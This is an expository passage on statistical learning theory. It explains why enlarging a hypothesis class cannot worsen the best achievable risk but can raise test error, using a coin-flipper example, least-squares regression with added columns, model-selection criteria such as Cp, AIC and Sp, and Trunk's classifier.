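# Why a larger hypothesis class always contains the simpler predictor but need not have lower test error

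## What containment guarantees and what it leaves open

Supervised machine learning builds prediction rules from examples that come with their correct answers. A spam filter, for instance, learns from mail that people have already sorted. Before fitting starts, someone chooses which rules the method may pick from, such as straight lines only or curves as well, ten input variables or fifty, or a network of four layers or forty. Often one choice contains another. A quadratic whose squared term has coefficient zero is a straight line, so moving from lines to quadratics keeps every line and adds curves. The best rule in the larger class is therefore at least as good as the best rule in the smaller one. But people use the rule that training picks, which may not be the best available, and that rule can be worse when training picks from the larger class.

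### Terms

A *predictor* is a function from inputs to outputs. A spam filter, for example, maps an email, coded as a list of numbers, to "spam" or "not spam". A model's *hypothesis class* is the set of all predictors the model can express. The class of straight lines contains one predictor for each pair of slope and intercept. The class of a neural network with a fixed design contains every function that some setting of its weights produces.

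A *loss* measures how wrong a single prediction is. In the worked example below, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Regression usually uses the squared distance between prediction and truth. *Training error* is the average loss on the examples used to fit the predictor, and *test error* is the average loss on new examples from the same source. The expected value of the test error is the *risk*. With a loss of 0 or 1, a predictor's risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong.

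We can compute the training error, but we can't compute the risk directly because we don't know the distribution that the examples come from. Much of learning theory concerns when the training error is a fair guide to the risk, and it assumes that training and fresh examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, which seems right. Every argument in this section except the two containment inequalities depends on it.

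A *learning rule* is the procedure that maps a training sample to one predictor in the class. It includes the optimiser, the starting point and any penalty that favours some predictors over others. The simplest learning rule is *empirical risk minimisation*, which returns a predictor with the lowest training error in the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this description is incomplete, because several predictors may share the lowest training error, and something else must then determine which one is returned.

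### Two inequalities that always hold

Let $H$ be a hypothesis class and $H'$ a larger one that contains it. Usually the containment comes from switching the extra parameters off. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, for instance, embed narrower networks in wider ones by inserting zeros among the weights. Write $R(h)$ for the risk of a predictor $h$ and $\hat R_S(h)$ for its training error on the sample $S$. Then

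$$\min_{h \in H'} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H} R(h),$$

because every predictor that competes for the minimum on the right also competes on the left. And

$$\min_{h \in H'} \hat R_S(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H} \hat R_S(h),$$

for the same reason, whatever the sample. (Where no predictor attains the minimum, read "greatest lower bound".)

Both inequalities are facts about minima over sets, and their proofs assume nothing about data, networks or noise. They therefore hold whenever $H'$ contains the old class, but they carry little information. Neither applies to a model that swaps one input variable for another, because the new class doesn't contain the old one. Both also concern the predictors available in the class, not the one an optimiser finds. An optimiser that searches $H'$ badly can return a predictor with a higher training error than the old one, even though the second inequality still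 holds.

### The inequality that does not follow

Let $\hat h$ be the predictor that training returns from $H$, and $\hat h'$ the one it returns from $H'$. Ideally, $R(\hat h') \le R(\hat h)$. Since $\hat h$ also belongs to $H'$, a learning rule that selected predictors by their risk would never return a worse one. But empirical risk minimisation selects by training error. Ties aside, it replaces $\hat h$ exactly when some predictor in $H'$ but not in $H$ has lower training error, either because that predictor is better or because it fits this particular sample well by chance.

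A small example can be worked out in full. Let $H$ contain a single predictor, the good rule, which is wrong on 30% of examples. Let $H'$ contain the good rule and 1,000 coin-flippers. Each coin-flipper is a table of answers filled in by tossing a fair coin before any data arrived, so it is wrong on any given example with probability one half, independently of the other coin-flippers and the good rule. The lowest risk in both classes is 30%. With $H$, the learning rule always returns the good rule because it is the only predictor in the class.

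Now take 20 training examples and apply empirical risk minimisation to $H'$. The number of mistakes that the good rule makes on the sample, $K$, follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and probability 0.3. A single coin-flipper makes $k$ mistakes or fewer with probability

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{2^{20}} \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{20}{j}.$$

All 1,000 of them make more than $k$ mistakes with probability $(1-F(k))^{1000}$, so at least one does as well as $k$ with probability $1-(1-F(k))^{1000}$. The values are these:

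| Mistakes by the good rule | Probability | One given coin-flipper does as well or better | At least one of 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.002% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.02% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 0.13% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 0.59% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 17.9% | 2.1% | over 99.9% |
| 6 or more | 58.4% | 5.8% or more | over 99.9% |

Multiplying the second column by the fourth and adding up gives the overall probability that some coin-flipper ties or beats the good rule:

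$$\sum_{k=0}^{20} P(K=k)\,\bigl[1-(1-F(k))^{1000}\bigr] \approx 0.950.$$

If ties go to the good rule, a coin-flipper must make fewer training mistakes to be chosen. Replacing $F(k)$ by $F(k-1)$ in the sum gives an 87% chance that at least one does. The expected risk of the returned predictor is about 47% if ties go to the good rule and 49% if they go to the coin-flippers, against 30% for the smaller class. The average training error falls from 30% to about 15%, because the luckiest of the 1,000 coin-flippers typically makes only three mistakes in 20. Both guaranteed inequalities still hold, although the returned predictor is barely better than guessing.

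Abu-Mostafa's Caltech lecture slides illustrate the mechanism with coin flips. A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads ten times in a row. If 1,000 fair coins are each flipped ten times, the chance that at least one comes up heads every time is above 60%, simply because there are more attempts.

More data fixes the problem in this example. With 200 training examples, the good rule makes 60 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5, and a coin-flipper makes 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The difference has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 9.6, so a tie is more than four standard deviations from the mean. The exact binomial probability that a given coin-flipper ties or beats the good rule is about 1 in 45,000. Multiplying by the 1,000 coin-flippers gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the probability that at least one does. The full sum, with 200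 in place of 20, gives 1.0%. It is lower because the coin-flippers tend to catch up on the same samples, where the good rule does unusually badly, and the multiplication counts each of them separately. The good rule therefore makes fewer training mistakes than every coin-flipper about 99% of the time, and the expected risk is 30.2%.

### Where the risk comes from

The standard way to keep track of these effects is to split the risk of the returned predictor into four parts. Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that any predictor whatever could have, inside the class or outside it. Let $h_S$ be the predictor that the learning rule aims at on the sample $S$, which for empirical risk minimisation is the one with the lowest training error, and let $\hat h$ be the predictor that training in fact delivers. Then

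$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{R^*}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\min_{h\in H} R(h) - R^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(h_S) - \min_{h\in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h_S)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

This is an identity. Everything on the right cancels except $R(\hat h)$.

The unavoidable error exists because inputs do not always determine the answer. For example, two identical emails may be spam to one person and not to another. *Approximation error* is how much worse the best predictor in the class is than the best possible one. *Estimation error* is the extra risk from using a finite sample to choose a predictor from the class. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added the fourth term, *optimisation error*, because computing time, rather than the number of examples, is often the limit on very large data sets. It can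 then be better to stop an optimiser early and process more data.

Definitions of these errors vary slightly. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) includes the unavoidable error in the approximation error and mentions the other convention in a footnote. Jiao and colleagues measure optimisation error as a gap in training error, which can never be negative. When measured in risk, as above, optimisation error can be negative, because a run that stops early may produce a predictor that does better on fresh data than the one it was converging to.

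Enlarging the class does not change the unavoidable error, since $R^*$ does not depend on $H$. The approximation error falls or stays the same, by the first containment inequality. No theorem fixes the direction of the other two terms, estimation error and optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet tabulate what typically happens as the class grows. Approximation error falls, while estimation error and computing time rise, and they mark no direction for optimisation error. Nowak (2007), in *Introduction to Complexity Regularization*, draws approximation error as a falling curve and estimation error as a rising one, with the best class somewhere in between.

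In the coin-flip example, enlarging the class leaves the approximation error unchanged. It raises the estimation error from zero to between 17 and 19 percentage points with 20 examples, or to 0.2 points with 200. The optimisation error is zero because a computer can check all 1,001 rules.

Enlarging the class can also reduce the estimation error. Suppose the answers in this example follow from the inputs, and add to $H'$ a predictor that is never wrong. It makes no mistakes on the 20 training examples. A given coin-flipper does equally well in about one in a million samples, and at least one of the 1,000 coin-flippers does so in about 0.1% of samples. Empirical risk minimisation therefore almost always returns the perfect predictor. Adding it increases the class from 1,001 predictors to 1,002 and reduces the estimation error from 17 points or more to less than a tenth of a point.

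### Uniform convergence, and why a growing bound proves little

The main tool for controlling estimation error is *uniform convergence*, a guarantee that training error is close to risk for every predictor in the class at once. For a finite class of $|H|$ predictors and $n$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{h\in H}\,\bigl|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\bigr| \;\le\; \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

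*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this in two steps. For one predictor chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ at $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of $|H|$ predictors has such a gap is at most $|H|$ times that. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

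Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* how a guarantee for empirical risk minimisation follows from three inequalities. The risk of the returned predictor is at most its training error plus $\varepsilon$. Its training error is no higher than that of the best predictor in the class. The best predictor's training error is at most its own risk plus $\varepsilon$. The estimation error is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

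Most classes of interest are infinite, and for them a measure of *capacity* replaces $\ln|H|$. The usual measure for yes-or-no prediction is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines that divide a plane. The bound on the gap is then of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Capacity often grows with the number of parameters, but not always. Sterkenburg gives the example of the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, a family with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

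None of these quantities can shrink as the class grows. A larger class has more predictors, and its VC dimension is at least as high. The left-hand side of the formula cannot fall either, because it is a maximum over the predictors in the class, and adding predictors cannot lower a maximum. This does not prove that larger classes predict worse.

A larger bound does not prove that the test error is higher. The left-hand side is the largest gap anywhere in the class, and the returned predictor need not be the one with that gap. The right-hand side is only an upper bound on the largest gap, so it can rise without any gap changing. The coin-flip class shows how loose the bound can be. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $\varepsilon = 0.51$ for 20 examples and 0.16 for 200. Adding $2\varepsilon$ to the best available risk of 30% gives a guarantee of 133% in the first case, which is vacuous,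 and 63% in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin. Yet at 200 examples the learning rule returns the good rule 99% of the time. To guarantee that the learning rule returns the good rule, the formula needs $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, which takes 530 examples. Adding the perfect predictor then lowers the risk sharply but raises $\varepsilon$ only negligibly, because the formula depends on the number of predictors and not on how good any of them is.

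Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give upper and lower limits on the sample size that learning requires, both proportional to the VC dimension when the dimension is large, so the dependence on capacity is not an artefact of a loose proof. But the lower limit concerns the worst possible source of data. If a class can label some set of $2m$ inputs in every way, then for any learning rule there is a source on which some predictor in the class is never wrong, while the learning rule, given $m$ examples, returns a predictor with risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This source is constructed to defeat the learning rule, and real data such as email or house prices need not come from one like it. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the theory leaves open whether a complex class works well on the distributions that suit it. For example, some networks fit their training data exactly and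 still predict well, although the guarantee no longer applies to them.

The bound also doesn't depend on the learning rule, because it covers every predictor in the class. With the same 1,001 rules and 20 examples, the learning rule could instead return the good rule unless another rule makes at least six fewer mistakes. The class and $\varepsilon$ are unchanged, but a coin-flipper now replaces the good rule only 12% of the time, and the expected risk drops from nearly one half to about 32%. This built-in preference is a simple form of *regularisation*. Its drawback is that if the class also contains the perfect predictor, the learning rule can't choose it when the good rule makes five or fewer mistakes on the sample, which happens 42% of the time.

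## Adding columns to a least-squares regression

In the coin-flip example, the general bound was so loose that we couldn't tell how much harm the extra rules did. For least-squares regression with Gaussian inputs, we can calculate the harm exactly in a few steps. The data form a table with one row per example, one column per input variable, and a column for the answer $y$. A linear predictor multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared training errors. Adding input columns enlarges the hypothesis class, which still contains every earlier predictor because the new coefficients can be zero. A computer can solve the least-squares problem exactly, so the optimisation error is zero.

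### The price of $d$ columns

Suppose that $y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$. The $d$ inputs in $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and does not depend on the inputs. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and let $\mathbf{y}$ and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ hold the $n$ training answers and their noise. The fitted coefficients are

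$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y} = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\boldsymbol\varepsilon .$$

The last term is the estimation error in the coefficients. On a fresh input $x_0$ the prediction is off by $x_0^\top(\hat\beta-\beta)$. Squaring this and averaging over the fresh input, the noise and the training inputs gives

$$\text{excess risk} = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma\,(X^\top X)^{-1}\right].$$

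$X^\top X/n$ is the sample's estimate of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If that estimate were perfect, the excess risk would be $\sigma^2 d/n$. But the formula for the excess risk contains the inverse of the estimate, and the average of an inverse is larger than the inverse of the average, so the average excess risk is higher than $\sigma^2 d/n$. With one column, $X^\top X$ is the sum of the squared inputs. Samples in which this sum is small leave the slope very uncertain, and they raise the average more than samples with a large sum lower it.

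To get the exact value, note that least squares makes the same predictions if invertible linear combinations of the columns replace the columns themselves. We can therefore take the inputs to be independent with variance 1. The $j$-th diagonal entry of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is then one divided by the residual sum of squares from regressing column $j$ on the other $d-1$ columns. That residual sum has a chi-squared distribution with $n-d+1$ degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom has mean $1/(k-2)$. Each of the $d$ entries contributes $1/(n-d-1)$, so

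$$\text{excess risk} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}, \qquad n > d+1.$$

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, reach the same formula from the known mean of the inverse matrix, $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$.

The derivation also shows why each added column raises the excess risk by more than the one before. Least squares estimates each coefficient from the part of its column that the other columns can't reproduce, and every new column shrinks that part. With 50 examples and noise variance 1, the excess risk is 0.11 with 5 columns, 1.04 with 25, 4.4 with 40, and 48 with 48 columns. Neither $\beta$ nor $\Sigma$ appears in the result, so the excess risk is the same for strong and weak signals, and for correlated and uncorrelated inputs.

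### When extra columns are worth their price

Now compare a regression on $p$ columns with one on $q$ columns that include them. Suppose the larger regression is correct, in the sense that the answer is a linear function of all $q$ inputs plus noise. The smaller one leaves out $q-p$ inputs that matter. Where the omitted inputs correlate with the included ones, the fitted coefficients pick up part of their signal. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the part that remains. With jointly Gaussian inputs that remainder is independent of the $p$ included columns, so it acts exactly like additional noise. Adding the noise variance to the excess risk gives the expected test errors:

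$$\text{$p$ columns: } (\sigma^2+\tau^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}, \qquad\qquad \text{$q$ columns: } \sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n-q-1}.$$

The larger regression has the lower expected test error exactly when

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2} > \frac{q-p}{n-q-1}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n > q+1+(q-p)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Sudjianto and Burakov prove this condition in a slightly more general form, where the smaller regression may use any fixed linear combinations of the inputs. *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (Leeb, 2008) allows both regressions to be wrong. The same formula then holds for each regression, with $\sigma^2$ replaced by the variance that its columns leave unexplained.

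As an example, let $\sigma^2=1$, $\tau^2=0.5$, $p=5$ and $q=25$. For a regression on $d$ columns, the expected training error is the unexplained variance times $(n-d)/n$. The other rows give the parts of the expected test error defined earlier.

| | 5 columns, $n=50$ | 25 columns, $n=50$ | 5 columns, $n=200$ | 25 columns, $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
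| Unavoidable error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approximation error | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Estimation error | 0.17 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Test error | 1.67 | 2.04 | 1.54 | 1.14 |

With 50 examples, the 20 extra columns remove 0.50 of approximation error but add 0.87 of estimation error. Training error falls by almost two thirds, while test error rises from 1.67 to 2.04. The extra columns would lower test error only if the omitted signal exceeded 0.83 times the noise variance, and it is only 0.5 times. With 200 examples, that threshold drops to 0.11, and the larger regression has clearly lower test error. At 66 examples, both regressions have an expected test error of 1.625.

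A false model can therefore have lower test error than a true one. The five-column regression omits 20 inputs that affect the answer, and no amount of data would bring its test error below 1.5. The 25-column regression's test error would approach 1 with more data, but at 50 examples it is still far from that. So a smaller regression's better predictions are not evidence that the omitted inputs have no effect. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, remarks that when there are many inputs, a regression on a few of them usually predicts more accurately than a regression on all.

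These figures are averages over training samples. Leeb gives the full distribution of the risk, from which the spread can be calculated. At 50 examples, the risk has a standard deviation of 0.44 for the 25-column predictor and 0.12 for the five-column one. In roughly one sample in five, the 25-column predictor has a risk below 1.67, the average for the five-column predictor, so a single data set can rank the two differently from the averages.

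### Fixed and random inputs

Much of classical regression theory treats the inputs as fixed, so the test examples have the same input values as the training examples and only the noise is new. This suits a designed experiment, in which the experimenter can set the same doses or temperatures again. In the derivation above, $X^\top X/n$ then replaces $\Sigma$ and cancels against the inverse, so the excess risk is exactly $\sigma^2 d/n$ whatever the distribution of the inputs.

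Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, calculate what random Gaussian inputs add to this:

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\cdot\frac{d+1}{n-d-1}.$$

With 25 columns and 50 examples, estimation error adds 0.50 to the expected test error if the inputs are fixed and 1.04 if they are random. With 200 examples, it adds 0.125 and 0.144, so the difference between fixed and random inputs matters mainly when the number of columns is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples.

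The reason for the difference is clearest when two columns nearly coincide in the training sample. The data then determine the sum of their coefficients much more precisely than each coefficient separately. Only the sum matters at the training inputs, so the predictions there are still good, but errors in the separate coefficients affect the prediction at a new input where the columns differ. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, if the noise is independent of the inputs, the expected error of least squares is at least as high with random inputs as with fixed ones, for any input distribution. This need not hold for other learning rules. They show that ridge regression, which penalizes the squared coefficients, can have lower error with random inputs when the penalty is heavy.

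Whether the inputs are fixed can change which model has the lower expected test error. If all 25 columns in the same example keep their training values at test time, including the 20 that the smaller regression ignores, the expected test error at 50 examples is 1.55 for the five-column regression and 1.50 for the larger one. The break-even sample size falls from 66 to 45, and between those two sizes the better model depends on whether the inputs will repeat.

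In observational data, new inputs usually differ from those used to fit the regression. Breiman and Spector (1992), in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*, give the example of a teacher who has a freshman class fill in a questionnaire and regresses one answer on the others. Next year's class will give different answers, so it is more realistic to measure test error on random inputs than on the original ones.

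Breiman and Spector also ran a simulation with 40 inputs, 60 examples and noise variance 1. Dividing their summed errors by 60 gives the full regression an excess risk per example of about 0.7 with fixed inputs and about 2 with random Gaussian inputs. For the random inputs, the formula gives 40/19, or 2.1. Small regressions had much lower error than the full one. Even when 21 of the 40 true coefficients were nonzero, regressions on four to six inputs had the lowest error. With 160 examples, the best regressions used nine to eleven inputs.

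### What the formulas assume

The Gaussian assumption on the inputs gives the exact mean of the inverse matrix and makes the omitted signal independent of the included columns. When inputs have long tails, a few extreme rows can largely determine the fit, and the excess risk can be much higher. In Breiman and Spector's simulation, lognormal inputs, which are skewed and occasionally extreme, raised the excess risk per example above 5, more than twice what the formula predicts. Rosset and Tibshirani found the formula very accurate for bounded inputs in a test with 50 columns and 100 examples, but clearly too low for a long-tailed distribution.

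More data reduces this problem. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random Design Analysis of Ridge Regression*, analyse random inputs that need not be Gaussian, under a condition that limits how extreme a single input can be. They show that once the sample is large enough, the error from estimating the covariance matrix becomes a second-order effect, and the excess error is roughly $\sigma^2 d/n$, as it is for fixed inputs.

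The other assumptions are less demanding but still matter. The training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The noise has constant variance and does not depend on the inputs, but the result for the expected risk of the correct regression holds even if the noise is not Gaussian. The inputs have mean zero and the regression has no intercept; fitting one changes the numbers slightly. The regression is fitted by least squares without a penalty, and the columns are chosen before seeing the response values.

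### Estimating the price from the training data

Nobody knows $\sigma^2$ or $\tau^2$ in practice, so statisticians estimate test error by correcting the training error. For a correctly specified regression on $d$ columns with fixed inputs, the expected training error is $\sigma^2(1-d/n)$, because the coefficients fit some of the noise. The expected test error is $\sigma^2(1+d/n)$, because the fitted noise distorts the predictions. Mallows's $C_p$ adds the difference, $2\sigma^2d/n$, to the training error, usually with $\sigma^2$ estimated from the regression on all available columns. Rosset and Tibshirani note that the difference is the same when the regression omits relevant inputs.

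Akaike's information criterion (AIC) comes from a different goal, which is to estimate how close the fitted probability distribution is to the true one. For choosing between regressions it is equivalent to multiplying the training error by $e^{2d/n}$, which is nearly the same correction as $C_p$ when $d/n$ is small. The $S_p$ criterion, which Leeb traces back to Tukey, is built for random inputs. It multiplies the training error by

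$$\frac{n(n-1)}{(n-d)(n-d-1)}.$$

Leeb shows that with Gaussian data this gives an unbiased estimate of the expected test error, even for a regression that omits relevant inputs.

Putting the expected training errors of the example at $n=50$ into the three criteria gives these values:

| | 5 columns | 25 columns | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_p$ | 1.55 | 1.50 | 25 columns |
| AIC, as a multiple of training error | 1.65 | 1.36 | 25 columns |
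| $S_p$ | 1.67 | 2.04 | 5 columns |
| Test error, fixed inputs | 1.55 | 1.50 | 25 columns |
| Test error, random inputs | 1.67 | 2.04 | 5 columns |

$C_p$ correctly estimates the fixed-input error, but anyone who uses it to select a model for predicting on new inputs will choose the wrong one here. AIC makes the same choice by a wider margin. Leeb shows that AIC systematically underestimates the random-input error when the number of columns is not small compared with the number of examples. With 200 examples, all three criteria select the larger regression. Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff (2020) note more generally, in *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs*, that criteria for fixed inputs can be biased when the inputs are random.

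The difference can also be expressed by changing the column count. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, define a count for random inputs that can replace $d$ in the $C_p$ correction. By their definition, the 25 columns in the example count as 38.5 on average and the five as 5.3. Adding $2\times 38.5/50$ to the training error of 0.50 gives the correct 2.04. In their numerical studies, using this estimate to choose a regression tended to give a smaller one than using $C_p$ or AIC.

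All of these corrections become unreliable if the analyst searches through many sets of columns and keeps the one that fits best. As with the coin-flippers, the chosen set's training error is low partly by luck, and a correction based only on the number of columns in that set doesn't account for this. Breiman and Spector used the data to choose which inputs to remove, one at a time, and found that $C_p$ was badly biased afterwards. They expected $S_p$ to do no better.

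Leeb proves that $S_p$ can choose well among many candidates, but the proof requires the logarithm of the number of candidates to be small compared with $n(1-r)^3$, where $r$ is the largest number of columns in any candidate divided by $n$. In Breiman and Spector's smaller setting there are $2^{40}$ possible sets of columns, with a logarithm of about 28, while $n(1-r)^3$ is only 2.2, so the two results don't conflict. Breiman and Spector recommend resampling methods such as cross-validation instead of $S_p$. "Adding probes to a toolkit and choosing by validation" covers selection on held-out data.

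### How many columns to enter

Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, studied how many columns to use when they are added in a fixed order. They determined the number that minimises the expected squared prediction error and showed that it is a small fraction of the number of examples. They also proved that the $S_p$ criterion is asymptotically optimal for choosing this number as the number of available columns grows.

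The test-error formula makes the small fraction plausible. Suppose the columns together explain everything except the noise. A regression that uses half as many columns as there are examples has an expected test error of at least about $2\sigma^2$, however much data there is. If the number of columns instead grows more slowly than the number of examples, the omitted signal and the error from estimating the coefficients both shrink to zero, and the test error approaches $\sigma^2$.

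As an illustration, let $\sigma^2=1$ and suppose the signal left over after $p$ columns has variance $1/p$. The expected test error is then proportional to

$$\frac{1+1/p}{n-p-1},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p=\sqrt n-1$. The best choice is 9 columns for 100 examples and 99 for 10,000. The number of columns grows, while their share of the sample size falls from 9% to 1%. Other rates of decline give other numbers, so this is not a general rule for choosing $p$.

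The best set of columns therefore depends on the sample size as well as the subject matter. Azriel and Rinott (2020), in *Optimal selection of sample-size dependent common subsets of covariates*, apply this idea to a hospital that wants to predict how long patients' visits to each doctor will last. They use more inputs for doctors with many recorded visits than for doctors with few. They compare two sets of columns by how many examples one needs to match the other's prediction error. In the earlier example, the 25-column regression needs 64 examples to do as well as the five-column regression does with 50.

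Breiman and Freedman considered only regressions with at most as many columns as examples. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) extends the Gaussian analysis to regressions with more columns than examples, where many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly and the formulas above no longer apply. The section "More features than training examples" covers this case.

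## Trunk's classifier, where every added feature is informative

Useless inputs can harm a classifier. In *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026), for instance, a high-variance direction with no information about the class worsens a common linear classifier. *A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) gives a more surprising example, with an unlimited number of input variables, or *features*, that all help to tell two classes apart. A classifier that uses the true class means makes fewer mistakes with each added feature, and its error tends to zero. But if it has to estimate the means from a fixed number of examples, its error falls at first, then rises towards that of random guessing.

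### The best achievable error never rises

Call the classes A and B. For one combination $x$ of feature values, let $a$ be the probability that a random example belongs to A and has those values, and let $b$ be the same for B. The best possible classifier answers with the more probable class, so this combination contributes $\min(a,b)$ to its error. A new feature splits $a$ into parts $a_v$, one for each value $v$ of the feature, and $b$ into parts $b_v$. The contribution becomes

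$$\sum_v \min(a_v,b_v)\;\le\;\min\Bigl(\sum_v a_v,\ \sum_v b_v\Bigr)=\min(a,b),$$

because each term on the left is at most $a_v$ and also at most $b_v$. Adding up over all $x$ proves that the new feature can't raise the lowest achievable error. (For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.) This is the first containment inequality again, since a classifier that may use the new feature may also ignore it.

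Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2004), in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, remark that researchers treat this fact as a postulate and seldom write out the proof. In one of their examples, 30% of cases belong to A and 70% to B, so always answering B gives an error of 30%. Adding a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 15% of A and 75% of B lowers the error to 22%. If the feature were "yes" for 40% of A and 60% of B, it would still carry information about the class, but B would be the more likely class for either value, so the error would stay at 30%.

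The proof requires a classifier that knows $a$ and $b$. In practice the classifier has to estimate them.

### Trunk's problem

The two classes are equally common. Within each class, the features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. Feature $i$ has mean $1/\sqrt i$ in the positive class and $-1/\sqrt i$ in the negative class. Each feature used alone predicts the class better than chance, but later features are weaker. The error is 15.9% with the first feature, 46.0% with the hundredth and 49.6% with the ten-thousandth.

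Let $\mu$ be the vector of positive-class means. If $\mu$ is known, the best classifier computes the score $\mu^\top x=\sum_i \mu_i x_i$ and answers "positive" when it is above zero. For a positive example, the score has mean and variance both equal to

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac1i .$$

For the positive class, the error is the probability that the score falls below zero, which is $\Phi(-\sqrt S)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The negative class has the same error by symmetry. Since $S$ grows without limit, roughly as $\ln d+0.58$, the error tends to zero.

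Now suppose that the classifier has to estimate $\mu$ from $N$ training examples. Reversing the signs of the features in the negative examples gives all $N$ of them mean $\mu$, and their average $\hat\mu$ is the natural estimate. Each $\hat\mu_i$ equals $\mu_i$ plus independent noise of variance $1/N$. The classifier uses $\hat\mu$ as if it were $\mu$, so its score is $\hat\mu^\top x$. For a fresh positive example, the product $\hat\mu_i x_i$ has mean $\mu_i^2$ and variance

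$$\Bigl(\mu_i^2+\frac1N\Bigr)\bigl(\mu_i^2+1\bigr)-\mu_i^4=\Bigl(1+\frac1N\Bigr)\mu_i^2+\frac1N .$$

Adding up over the features and treating the sum as normal gives

$$\text{error}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{S}{\sqrt{(1+1/N)\,S+d/N}}\right).$$

*Statistical Pattern Recognition* (Jain, Duin and Mao, 2000) gives the same formula. The normal approximation is good when there are many features but rough when there are few. For a given $\hat\mu$, the exact error is $\Phi(-\hat\mu^\top\mu/\lVert\hat\mu\rVert)$. The last column of the table is the numerical average of this error over training samples of ten examples.

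| Features | $S$ | Error, known means | Error, estimated means (formula) | Error, estimated means (numerical average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 18.1% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 2.93 | 4.35% | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.14% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.31% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 0.09% | 37.9% | 37.9% |

The formula gives the lowest error, 7.0%, at 23 features, where the numerical average is about 6.5%. With 10,000 features, the classifier given the true means makes about one mistake in 1,100, while the one that estimates them does worse than it would with the first feature alone.

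The training error does not reveal this problem. By a similar normal approximation, it falls from about 4% with 10 features to well below 0.1% with 100. Each training example is included in the average used to classify it, and with many features this overlap makes a correct classification almost certain.

### Why the noise wins

Feature $i$ adds $1/i$ to the mean of the score and at least $1/N$ to its variance, however weak the feature is. Doubling the number of features therefore adds only about 0.69 to $S$ but doubles the noise term $d/N$. Between 100 and 1,000 features, the mean of the score rises by 44%, from 5.19 to 7.49, while its standard deviation rises from 4.0 to 10.4. As $d$ grows, the mean grows like $\ln d$ and the standard deviation like $\sqrt{d/N}$. Their ratio therefore tends to zero, and the error tends to one half.

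The limit of the error therefore depends on how quickly the features weaken. If the means shrank like $i^{-1/4}$, the signal would grow like $\sqrt d$, as fast as the noise, and the error would level off. If they shrank more slowly, the error would tend to zero even with estimated means.

More examples postpone the turning point but don't remove it. Treating $S$ as a smooth function that grows at rate $1/d$, the formula has its minimum where

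$$d=(N+1)\,\frac{S}{S-2}.$$

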